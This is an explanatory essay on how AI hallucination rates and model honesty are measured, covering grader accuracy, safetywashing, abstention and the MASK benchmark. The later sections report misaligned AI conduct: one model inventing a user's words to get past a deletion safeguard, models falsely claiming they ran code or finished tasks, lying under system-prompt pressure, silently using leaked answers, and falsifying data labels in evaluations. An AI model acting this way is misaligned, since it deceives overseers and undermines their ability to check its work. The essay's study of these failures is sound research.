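OpenAI hasn't given those two numbers for its grader. For GPT-5, it had people independently judge claims the grader extracted from the replies, and their judgments matched the grader's 75% of the time. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did.

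The 75% agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how OpenAI chose the claims. The grader found errors in at most 12.9% of any model's claims. If people found errors about as often, a useless grader that marked every claim as true would have agreed with them more than 85% of the time on a random sample. OpenAI may have chosen an unusually large share of doubtful claims, which would be a sensible way to test a grader, or the agreement may have been poor. The check also didn't cover false statements that the grader had failed to extract.

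In *Long-form factuality in large language models*, Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) found much the same for an older grader that also searched the web. It agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with the grader in 76, which supports OpenAI's view that people are not a perfect standard either. But if the grader was wrong in about a quarter of the disagreements, it was wrong on about 7% of all the claims, which is a lot when a developer is trying to measure an error rate of 1% or 5%. Newer graders are probably better, but a developer would need to report by how much.

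For the public prompts, OpenAI used o3 as the grader. It first listed all the relevant factual claims in a reply, then checked them on the web in batches of ten and marked each as true, false or unsure. o3 was also one of the models being graded, and a model may miss errors that come from its own misconceptions. That would have lowered o3's measured hallucination rate and made GPT-5's improvement look smaller. Web access should reduce this problem, since the grader doesn't have to rely on its memory.

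An answer key makes grading easier, but keys contain mistakes. Google researchers who re-examined SimpleQA found wrong reference answers, redundant questions and an uneven mix of topics. Their corrected test, *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas and colleagues, 2025), has 1,000 questions instead of 4,326. If 3% of the answers in a key were wrong, a model that knew everything would appear to hallucinate on 3% of the questions. An error of that size hardly matters when a model's rate is 40%, but it would be large compared with a rate near zero.

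### Web access

A model that can search the web may look up an answer that it would otherwise have to recall or guess. OpenAI left browsing on for the GPT-5 test with ChatGPT conversations and off for SimpleQA, which is one reason the two tests produced such different rates. It ran the public prompts with and without browsing, and GPT-5 Thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3 either way, so better searching alone doesn't explain its advantage.

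The hallucination rate applies only to the setting in which OpenAI measured it, so a figure with browsing on is a poor guide to how often the same model hallucinates in an app without web access.

Web access can also cause grading errors. If the model copies a mistake from a web page and the grader finds the same page, the grader may mark the claim as true. It may also mark a correct answer in an old conversation as wrong, for example if the answer gives last year's tax threshold and the grader finds this year's without taking account of the date. OpenAI doesn't say how often either error happens.

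### The revision of Astra's hallucination rate

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 in a blog post that gave scores for many tests, including an "internal hallucination benchmark". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, an article for Fortune, compared archived copies of the post and found that the hallucination rates had changed twice in little more than a day:

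| Version of the post (US Eastern time) | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September, 2:23 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% | 66% |
| 3 September, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% | 79% |
| 4 September, evening | 4.2% | 12.2% | 66% |

OpenAI published the post shortly after 2 p.m., withdrew it, and then republished it with different figures. It first blamed a bug in its publishing software, then an internet outage. It later told Fortune that it couldn't disclose the reason for the withdrawal, but that it had nothing to do with the scores.

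A spokesperson said that most evaluation scores vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run, and that OpenAI had made fixes so that the numbers would be its "best estimate of available model performance". This is plausible in general, but it doesn't explain why the hallucination rate halved or why it went back up.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that companies sometimes rerun a test under different conditions until they get a better score. They said this can be done quickly and is "better for their marketing". Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by the changes, because models and test settings often shift in the last days before a launch. He would like companies to report what changed when they revise a score.

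The evidence for deliberate inflation is weak. OpenAI restored the higher hallucination rate by the following evening, and some of its other revisions raised the scores of Anthropic's models. The rates for Astra and Sol also fell by similar amounts, 2.2 and 2.8 points, which looks more like a change that affected both models, such as a different grader or set of prompts, than a lucky run for Astra. Astra had a much lower rate than Sol in every version.

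Reuel and Hardy also complained that the system card contains "barely any details about the evaluation" and leaves out the number of test items. Readers need that number to judge whether chance could explain the change. If the test had 500 items, a result of 4.2% would have a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points, and a second run could score 2% by chance, though that would be unusual. With 5,000 items, the margin would be about 0.6 points, and chance would be a very poor explanation.

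The benchmark may not measure factual errors. OpenAI's blog post *GPT-6 Astra* lists it in a table of alignment results, next to tests of whether the model gets around restrictions. The text above the table describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" and says that Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent what it can do. The benchmark's rates of 12.2% and 4.2% differ by a factor of 2.9, so the text and the table probably refer to the same test.

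If they do, the 4.2% is a rate of false statements about the model itself, such as claiming to have a tool it lacks. Such statements are closer to input hallucinations than to wrong dates or invented citations. The figure would not measure how often Astra gets facts wrong, and the hallucination chapter of the system card, which covers errors that users flagged, would describe a different test.

The post also says that the scores it reports are the best achieved at any level of reasoning effort. The 4.2% may therefore apply only to Astra's most favourable setting. By contrast, OpenAI ran its safety evaluations for the August update to GPT-5.6 at the lowest reasoning settings, because these account for the vast majority of use.

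### What a card needs to disclose

For outsiders to check a hallucination rate, a system card would have to include:

- the number of prompts, with a margin of error for the result
- how the developer chose the prompts, and which models' failures they include
- the exact version and settings of each model, including web access and reasoning effort
- what counts as a claim and as an error, and whether minor errors are included
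- how many correct claims the average reply contains, and how often the model declined to answer
- which model acted as the grader, what instructions it had, and how often it missed false claims and flagged true ones
- a dated record of any changes to the figures

OpenAI has published some details of its evaluations. It reported the number of correct claims per reply for GPT-5 and published the exact instructions it gave o3 as a grader. The Astra card has a dated change log, which includes the HealthBench correction. But the card's hallucination chapter doesn't state the number of conversations, name the models that made the flagged errors, or describe a grader.

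Privacy is a good reason not to publish the conversations, even with names removed, but it doesn't justify withholding the other items on the list, none of which would identify a user. A developer could also run the same grader on public prompts and publish the replies with the grader's verdict on each claim. Outsiders could then check a sample of the verdicts by hand and estimate how often the grader makes each kind of mistake. An independent auditor could do the same for the private conversations under a confidentiality agreement.

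## Whether factual accuracy can be told apart from general capability

A developer could disclose everything on that list and still face another objection. Perhaps the hallucination rate fell only because the new model is better at everything, and being better at everything isn't the same as being safe. Critics call it *safetywashing* when a company presents an improvement in general capability as an improvement in safety. Applied to hallucinations, the argument goes like this:

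1. A measure of safety progress should track something other than general capability.
2. Models make fewer factual errors as their general capability grows.
3. A fall in factual errors is therefore not distinct progress in safety.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) supports the first premise by comparing AI with ordinary computing, where engineers can easily tell a faster machine from a more secure one. If they couldn't, a company could pass off a gain in speed as security research. Capability and safety are harder to separate in AI, because a model that knows more and reasons better also scores higher on many tests meant to measure safety.

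The second premise is empirical. Ren and colleagues, most of them at the US research organisation Center for AI Safety, tried to measure how far it holds.

### How Ren and colleagues measured capability

The researchers collected the results of 26 openly available chat models on 12 standard tests in areas such as school mathematics, common-sense reasoning and medical exam questions. They rescaled the results so that every test had the same average and spread. Then they used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of the 12 results on which the models differ most. This combination is called the first principal component, and a model's value on it is its capability score. The scores ran from −7.56 for the smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 to 4.85 for Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B.

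One number can stand for general capability here because models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others. The first principal component accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results.

For each safety test, the researchers then calculated a Spearman correlation between the models' ranking on that test and their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at 81.5%, and the capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues treated anything under 40% as low.

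About half of the safety tests turned out to be closely tied to capability. These are the chat models' results for truthfulness and calibration:

| Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 81.2% |
| TruthfulQA, written answers: true and informative | 72.9% |
| TruthfulQA, written answers: true | 32.8% |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 89.2% |
| HaluEval, summaries | 34.2% |
| HaluEval, answers to questions | 18.4% |
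| Calibration, Brier score | 95.5% |
| Calibration, root mean square (RMS) error | 20.1% |

TruthfulQA has 817 questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise hallucinations in text it is shown, which is a different skill from avoiding them in its own replies. For the two calibration measures, the correlation is with accuracy on the same questions, not with the capability score.

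### What the truthfulness results support

Ren and colleagues conclude that tests of misconceptions and hallucinations are generally prone to safetywashing. Their figures are more mixed, since three of the six truthfulness results for chat models are below the 40% threshold.

The most relevant of the three correlations is the 32.8% for whether written answers are true. This measure counts a reply such as "I have no comment" in the model's favour, much as a hallucination rate calculated over all questions does with an abstention. The correlation rises to 72.9% when replies must also be informative. The measure most like a published hallucination rate was therefore only weakly related to capability, while the measures most like accuracy were strongly related to it.

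This is suggestive at best. With 26 models, a correlation of 33% is compatible with a true value from about zero to 60%. Among base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to be chatbots, the same measure had a correlation of 74.7%.

### Why calibration came out differently

The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and its stated confidence is always 60%, while another is right 90% of the time and its stated confidence is always 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.24 and the second 0.09.

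The reason is that the Brier score has two parts. If a model states confidence *c* and is right a share *a* of the time, its score is:

(a − c)² + a(1 − a)

The first part is the calibration error, which is zero for both models in the example. The second part depends only on accuracy and shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. RMS calibration error leaves out the second part, which is why its correlation with accuracy was 20.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while the Brier score's was 95.5%. On two other sets of questions, the correlation for RMS error was 47.9% and 38.6%, so describing it as low slightly understates it.

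The same reasoning explains the gap between calibration and the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. That version gives credit only for choosing the right answer, so a model that knows little will do badly even if it is well calibrated. Tests that both sound like measures of honesty can therefore differ greatly in how much they depend on knowledge.

### Old models and later research

The 26 models are old. They include Llama 2, Llama 3 and Falcon, but none of the commercial models of the time, because the researchers needed the probabilities each model assigns to possible answers. The models range from half a billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model) to 180 billion, and such a wide range tends to produce high correlations. Capability may predict truthfulness much less well among today's leading models than in this sample, just as height predicts basketball skill much less well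 among professional players than among all adults.

Later researchers have adopted the method more than they have replicated the truthfulness results. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of the claims academic papers make about AI capabilities, names the work of Ren and colleagues as the closest to its own approach, which is evidence of that work's influence but does not confirm its truthfulness results.

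The closest thing to a replication is *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), which compared 18 models on several tests of agent safety. The median correlation between tests was only 22%, too low to infer that they share a common safety factor. Some results also depended on which models were included. An apparent trade-off between two of the tests in a smaller group of models disappeared in the full group, and in one exploratory analysis, leaving out Meta's models reversed the direction of a result. Ren and colleagues tested only 26 models, eight of them versions of Qwen 1.5, so some of their correlations could be equally sensitive to the choice of models.

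### Knowing more and guessing less

The second premise treats factual accuracy as one thing, but a model can make fewer errors in two ways. The number of errors in 100 questions is:

questions the model fails to get right × share of those it answers wrongly instead of declining

A model's error count is the number of questions it doesn't get right multiplied by the share of those it answers wrongly instead of abstaining. Learning more facts reduces the first number, and abstaining when unsure reduces the second, which is the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate. For example, a model that gets 20 of 100 questions right and answers half of the other 80 wrongly makes 40 errors. If it learns the answers to 40 more questions and still answers half of the rest wrongly, it makes 20 errors. It would also make 20 errors if it guessed half as often without gaining any knowledge.

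Jackson and colleagues found that larger models had clearly higher accuracy on AA-Omniscience but not consistently lower hallucination rates. At the test's launch, GPT-5 at its high setting got 39% of questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, or about 49 errors per 100 questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, got only 16% right, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it made about 22 errors per 100 questions.

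General ability predicted AA-Omniscience scores no better than size did. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b scored well on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index but badly on AA-Omniscience, while the older Llama 3.1 405B did the opposite. The comparison was fair in November 2025, when the index didn't include AA-Omniscience. Later versions include it, so some correlation between the two is now built in.

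By September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on Jackson and colleagues' test, at 1%. It has roughly one billion parameters and is clearly not one of the most capable models.

Another test compares models with equal knowledge. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each correctly described 38.8% of the things they were asked about, but Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 58.7%. The whole difference came from abstention, as Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma less than 3%. The models are also almost the same size, so neither knowledge nor scale can explain why Gemma made nearly twice as many errors.

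### What happened as Claude improved

The total number of errors affects users, and it can fall solely because a model knows more, even when its AA-Omniscience hallucination rate rises. Results for two of Anthropic's leading models, ten months apart on the original version of the test, show how much this can matter. The numbers of wrong answers can be calculated from the published accuracy and net scores.

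| Per 100 questions | Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 36 | 67 |
| Wrong | 31 | 24 |
| Declined or partly answered | 33 | 9 |
| Hallucination rate | 48% | 73% |

Fable made fewer errors even though, when it didn't get a question right, it was much more likely to give a wrong answer than to decline. If it had given wrong answers to those questions at the older model's rate of 48%, it would have made about 16 errors instead of 24. Its extra knowledge more than accounts for the fall in errors, but more frequent wrong answers cancelled about half of the possible gain. Some of that increase may not be recklessness, since the questions a stronger model still gets wrong could be ones where there is good reason for confidence.

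For this pair of models, the second premise of the safetywashing argument holds for the number of errors but not for the tendency to guess. Citing the fall from 31 errors to 24 as the result of work on honesty or caution would be safetywashing.

### Errors that scale doesn't remove

Hallucination rates don't fall equally on every kind of question as models become more capable. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested models on requests for code that could not work, either because the task was theoretically impossible or because it required something that doesn't exist. On theoretically impossible tasks, the hallucination rate fell from 84% for the smallest group of models to 32% for the largest. But when the request named a plausible software package that didn't exist, the largest models still treated it as real 85% of the time in the two most convincing categories.

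The cleanest comparison in that study is between two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss that differ mainly in size. Both hallucinated on 46% of all prompts. The larger one hallucinated slightly less often on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) and about as often on invented package names (80% against 79%). The package failures are also more dangerous, because an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models tend to make up.

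*PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models with questions about concepts that don't exist, found that Qwen 3 models generally got better at abstaining as they grew larger, up to 14 billion parameters. But the 32-billion version hallucinated much more often, as did the 70-billion version of Llama 3, sometimes more than the smallest models in their families. Training on medical text had no consistent effect. It cut the hallucination rate on made-up biomedical terms from 90% to 47% for one model and raised it from 67% to 76% for another.

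*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) states as a theorem a limit on what extra reasoning time can do. The share of questions a model gets wrong equals the share it answers minus the share it gets right. Thinking for longer can't add facts the model never learned, so its knowledge limits the share it gets right. If that limit is 40% and the model answers 90% of the questions, it must get at least 50% wrong. A model that reasons better but answers more readily can therefore hallucinate more, as o3 did on PersonQA.

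### Training caution without adding knowledge

If abstention is separate from knowledge, developers should be able to train one without changing the other. The abstention experiments described earlier did this with mixed results. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model only on mathematics and then gave it SimpleQA's factual questions.

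The first attempt, which used the confidence thresholds that Kalai and colleagues proposed, failed. The thresholds had little effect on the model's behavior, and it declined too many questions even when errors carried no penalty.

Training was more successful when the model stated its confidence along with each answer. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that score and the stated confidence. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence therefore loses 0.81 points, while one given with 10% confidence loses 0.01. The model gets the most reward by answering correctly and accurately reporting how likely it is to be right.

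The model, a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, answered 6.2% of SimpleQA questions correctly before the training and 5.8% after. But its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46, about the same as that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got 54.5% right. The results imply that if a developer had withheld every answer with a stated confidence below 50%, the training would have reduced wrong answers from at least 80 per 100 questions to at most 46, with no gain in knowledge.

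Wu and colleagues say this proves that calibration is a skill independent of factual knowledge. It does show that training can improve one without the other. But a calibration error of 0.46 is still very large, and GPT-5, a far more capable model, had an error of 0.10. The match with Gemini 2.5 Pro reflects Gemini's poor calibration as much as the success of the training.

Capability may also help a model abstain when told to. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested three older OpenAI models that hallucinated on 30% to 50% of items. An instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient reduced this to 0% for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but they also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. GPT-3.5-turbo, the weakest of the three, still hallucinated on 6%. On a harder test where the models should always have abstained, GPT-3.5-turbo abstained only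 62% of the time, compared with 100% for the other two. A separate program that blocked unsupported answers worked almost equally well with all three models, so a developer needn't rely on the model's ability to follow the instruction.

### Whether a safety measure has to be separate from capability

The evidence so far concerns the second premise, which holds for accuracy and often fails for abstention. There is also a more basic objection to the first premise. If a car maker uses a stronger alloy to improve the engine, suspension and brakes, braking distance will correlate closely with the overall quality of its cars. The new cars still stop sooner, which protects pedestrians even though the engine improved too.

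Ren and colleagues are mainly interested in *differential safety progress*, meaning improvements that help safety more than they help a system's other qualities. This differs from a *safety outcome*, such as the number of people who take a wrong dose because a chatbot recommended it. A correlation between factual accuracy and general capability is evidence about differential progress, but it can't show that safety outcomes failed to improve. Ren and colleagues accept that greater capability can make models more truthful.

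The distinction matters most for deciding where research effort should go. If a problem shrinks as models grow, companies will reduce it anyway by making better products, so Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on problems that will persist or get worse. This is sensible advice for grantmakers, and on the evidence above it would favour work on abstention and on software packages that models invent, rather than on teaching models more facts.

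The distinction also matters for how much credit a developer deserves. If a company trains a larger model that makes fewer errors, users who rely on it as before are safer, but the company hasn't shown any special commitment to safety. Ren and colleagues go further and recommend that developers avoid claiming improved safety unless they have made differential progress. That is too strict, because "Patients will receive fewer wrong doses from this model" is a claim about safety, and its truth doesn't depend on what caused the improvement.

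The recommendation is more persuasive for claims about the safety of a model as a whole. Ren and colleagues scored models on knowledge useful for biological weapons, with more knowledge meaning a lower safety score. These scores had a correlation of −87.5% with capability. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) similarly describes preliminary evidence from several tests that more capable agents can be easier to attack or more prone to misbehave on their own. A gain in capability that reduces factual errors may therefore increase other dangers, and a hallucination rate would reflect only the drop in errors.

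A developer claiming differential progress could compare models with equal accuracy, or train the same model with and without its new method. Fewer errors at the same accuracy would be hard to attribute to general capability.

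## The difference between being wrong and being dishonest

A statement is honest if it matches what the speaker believes, whether or not it is true. A model that makes fewer errors at the same accuracy must be guessing less, but that does not by itself show that it is more honest. Anthropic's system cards cover factual hallucinations and honesty under one heading, which makes the two easy to conflate.

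Honesty here means not asserting what one doesn't believe. The little-known chemist born on 14 October gives four combinations:

| | The model believes its statement | The model does not believe its statement |
|---|---|---|
| True | Says 14 October and believes it: honest and correct | Says 14 October but believes it was 3 March: dishonest, yet correct |
| False | Says 3 March and believes it: an honest mistake | Says 3 March but believes it was 14 October: a lie |

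A test of factual recall marks replies only on whether they are correct, so it gives full credit for a dishonest answer that is correct and none for an honest mistake. A test of honesty has to mark replies on whether they are honest, regardless of whether they are correct.

The right-hand column also includes bluffs, where the model has no belief about the birthday and names a date anyway. A bluff is dishonest by this definition, but it isn't a lie in the usual sense, because the model doesn't think the date is false. Whether factual hallucination is a problem of honesty depends largely on how one classifies these bluffs.

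### Why honesty is part of alignment

A report on work that only the model has done is harder to check than a birthday, which anyone can look up in another source. An agent asked to repair a program may send back a short message that the repair works and every test passed. If that is false, the user may approve work they would otherwise have rejected and accept faults the message didn't mention. This illustrates OpenAI's argument that misreporting interferes with supervision.

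Anthropic found a small example when it monitored internal use of Claude Fable 5.1. The model needed the user's explicit approval to get past a safeguard and delete a job to free computing power. It quoted the user as writing "Bypass limit for deletes please", but the user had sent an approval of some kind and had never written those words. The invented quotation stood in for a human decision, which a factual error like a wrong birthday can't do. The model worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored.

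Developers supervise a model through its own reports and through monitoring programs that read its actions and written reasoning. OpenAI thinks actions alone would reveal many highly destructive kinds of misbehaviour. It is less confident about subtle kinds, such as deliberately doing badly on a test, because the actions can look like honest mistakes.

### How MASK tests for lying

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to measure honesty separately from accuracy. They complain that developers treat tests of factual accuracy as tests of honesty, which is similar to a complaint in *Safetywashing*, a paper several of them had also worked on. Their example is a 2023 document in which Anthropic described its honesty evaluations as testing whether models give accurate and factual information.

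MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. It has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public, each built around a fact that can be checked, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%). The test works like this:

1. The model receives a *pressure prompt*, which describes a realistic situation where a false statement would be useful, such as writing a press statement. The prompt doesn't explicitly tell it to lie.
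2. The researchers ask the model about the same fact three times without any pressure. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, they also ask two indirect questions.
3. Another language model reads all the replies and works out what position each one takes.
4. If the statement made under pressure contradicts a consistent belief, it counts as a lie. If the model dodges the question, or its unpressured answers disagree with one another, it doesn't.

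Accuracy is a separate measure of whether the model's belief is true. A model that wrongly believes the poverty rate was 15%, and says so under pressure, is inaccurate but honest.

The researchers compared 27 models from five families. Models trained with more computing tended to have higher accuracy (a correlation of 87.3%) but lower honesty scores (−59.9%). The honesty score is the share of examples in which the model did not lie.

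That second result is weaker than it looks, because a model can't lie about something if it has no belief about it. The last column below, calculated from the published results, excludes examples where the model dodged the question or had no consistent belief.

| Model | Accuracy | Honest | Lied | Dodged or no belief | Lies as a share of honest answers and lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.0% | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 49% |
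| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.1% | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 56% |
| Grok 2 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 67% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2% | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 36% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied in the fewest examples of any model tested and so had the best honesty score. But when it took a clear position on something it had a belief about, it lied about half the time. Ren and colleagues saw this problem and repeated the analysis without the examples where a model had no belief. The negative correlation became weaker. It disappeared when they also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted the model as lying if any of the ten responses was a lie.

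There is good evidence that larger models weren't more honest, but only poor evidence that they were less honest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most accurate model in the study and gave honest answers most often, so a developer's training choices probably affect honesty more than model size does.

Models could also become more honest without gaining new knowledge. Adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised the honesty of two small Llama 2 models by 12.2% and 8.8%. Adjusting the models' internal activity towards patterns associated with honesty raised it by 6.6% and 13.1%. The models still lied often with either method. All the models tested date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but Anthropic still uses the test.

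### False reports about the model's own work

MASK's questions are about facts in the world, while two of OpenAI's tests measure what models say about their own work. One gives the model coding tasks and counts misleading claims in its final message, for example that it ran a check or still has work running in the background. The other is the test with the disabled search tool. With both models at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading claims about its coding four times as often as GPT-6 Astra and failed to mention the disabled search tool ten times as often.

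These ratios don't show how common the behaviour is, because OpenAI picked the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without the instructions it normally uses in its products to discourage deception. But conditions were the same for both models, so the comparison is fair evidence that Astra reports its work more truthfully.

OpenAI later updated both tests and ran them on a smaller model, GPT-6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its coding nearly 8 times as often as GPT-6 Sol and ignored the broken search tool nearly 16 times as often. But GPT-6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on cybersecurity tests and slightly worse on debugging research code, so its more honest reports are unlikely to be a by-product of greater general ability. Critics of safetywashing ask for this sort of evidence.

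Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it had to label data. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. But when asked follow-up questions, it sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or held back a correction. At one of the higher reasoning settings, Astra's reasoning also mentioned in 41.1% of samples that it was being tested, so Apollo doesn't regard the low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

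Astra also made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, so in this case accuracy and honesty about its work improved together. OpenAI had planned to release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that it had become better at completing complex tasks. A model can evidently become more capable at tasks while reporting less reliably on what it did, although being good at complex tasks is not the same as being accurate about facts.

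*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported their work. Every sentence in such a report might be true. Neither a recall test nor MASK would catch the omission, because both assess only what the model asserts.

Anthropic's tests for input hallucinations include a situation similar to the broken search tool, in which a prompt asks a model to use a tool it doesn't have. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 made something up in 74% of these cases and Mythos Preview in about 15%. Earlier models often wrote fake results, as though a database or command line had responded. Mythos Preview said it lacked the tool and suggested an alternative.

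### Claude Mythos 5.1

Claude Mythos 5.1 is a useful test case because its results on honesty went in different directions. It is no longer Anthropic's newest model, since Mythos 5.2 has followed it, as thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes. These are the September 2026 results that bear on honesty:

| Measure | Basis | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Input hallucination (section 6.4.4) | About 4,100 simulated investigations | Significantly lower than previous models |
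| False claims of completion (section 6.4.4) | The same investigations | Lower than previous models |
| Honesty under pressure, MASK (section 6.5.2) | 904 results on public prompts | Lower than Claude models released since Mythos Preview |
| Lying about its own work (section 6.3.3) | Training episodes | 0.18%, against 0.16% to 0.30% for other recent models |
| Silent use of a leaked answer (section 6.5.4) | Coding tasks | 70.1%, in the middle of the range for recent models |

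The first two results come from the automated audit. An investigator model sets up a situation, for example by giving Mythos 5.1 files and tools, and a judge model scores Mythos 5.1's behaviour on several dozen scales that go up to 10. A false completion claim is a statement that a task is finished, successful or verified when it isn't. Anthropic averages the scores over all the investigations, including many where the behaviour was unlikely to come up, so it recommends using the averages mainly to compare models.

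Based on this audit, Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 "somewhat more honest" than earlier models. The improvement was in input hallucinations, completion claims and flattery. The other measures of misleading users, including deliberate deception and important omissions, stayed broadly similar.

On MASK, by contrast, Mythos 5.1 appeared less honest. With 904 results, the margin of error on a model's honesty rate is at most about 3.3 percentage points. Anthropic traces the drop to cases where the system prompt (the instructions a business gives a model before users arrive) steered Mythos 5.1 towards a false claim. For example, the model wrote that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. In its reasoning, it recognised that these claims were false but went along with them because it judged the request to be "low-harm".

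The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The completion claims and input hallucinations were mostly false statements that nobody had asked for, whereas the system prompt encouraged the false statements on MASK. Mythos 5.1 was also slightly more willing than Claude Opus 5 to help users do harm, so the drop on MASK may reflect greater obedience more than a new tendency to deceive, though what it wrote about the moon landing could still mislead readers.

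In coding tasks where someone had left the solution among the files, Mythos 5.1 used it without telling the user 70.1% of the time. That was less often than Opus 5 and more often than Mythos 5, although the difference from Mythos 5 could be due to chance. The classifier for lying flagged only 0.18% of training episodes, but it was applied to different tasks and used a different standard. Anthropic designed it to catch only clear contradictions between what a model did and what it reported, while the coding test counts cases where the model fails to mention the leaked solution. A developer that publishes only the rate of clear contradictions will make its model look far more candid than one that publishes the rate of omissions.

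### The difficulty of saying what a model believes

All of this assumes that a model has beliefs. Ren and colleagues avoid the philosophical dispute by defining a belief as an answer the model gives consistently when it isn't pressured to say otherwise. This definition has some support. Other researchers have found that a model that has learned that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris uses that fact across many prompts. Ren and colleagues also found that larger models passed their consistency checks more often, so the idea of belief seems to fit better as models improve.

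Under this definition, MASK can detect a model that changes its answer under pressure, but not one that gives the same false answer in every setting. If a developer trained a model to answer that way, MASK would record the false answer as the model's belief and count it as an inaccuracy rather than a lie.

Intent is also a difficulty, because the standard definition of a lie requires the speaker to want the listener to believe it. MASK tries to account for this by using realistic scenarios and leaving out silly or obviously fictional ones, but it doesn't check intent in each reply. Some of what it counts as lying could be closer to playing a role. When Mythos 5.1 writes that aliens built the pyramids, it matters whether the reader asked for conspiracy fiction or is trying to learn about Egypt.

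The researchers checked their labels in two ways. On 150 examples labelled by hand, the automated labels matched the human ones 86.4% of the time. After GPT-4o replied, they also tried to remove the pressure and asked it whether what it had said was true. Its answers matched the test's labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. This shows that GPT-4o usually had the information that its reply contradicted. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4o meant to deceive, because a model can recognise that a sentence is false without having intended to deceive anyone with it.

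A more direct approach is to examine the model's internal activity, which Anthropic does with a tool that translates it into a written description. In one session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and produced two candidate strategies. It wrote to the user that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", though it had no means of running code. The description of its internal activity at that point included the words "never actually ran it in the session". If the description is right, the false claim did not come from confusion about what the model had done.

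This kind of evidence could eventually separate lies from mistakes without relying on the model's own account. But the tool's descriptions are themselves generated text and could be wrong, and Anthropic mostly used it on sessions its monitoring had already flagged. One session can show that a knowing fabrication probably happened, but not what share of hallucinations are knowing fabrications.

### Whether a lower hallucination rate means a more honest model

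The best argument for linking error and dishonesty is that a model can avoid both by admitting ignorance. If it says "I don't know" instead of inventing a birthday, it avoids making a factual error and claiming knowledge it lacks. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer "about which it was in fact unsure". Such an answer is a factual hallucination if it is wrong, and its confidence is misleading even if it is right. Training that removes these cases makes a model more honest, and more accurate when it does answer.

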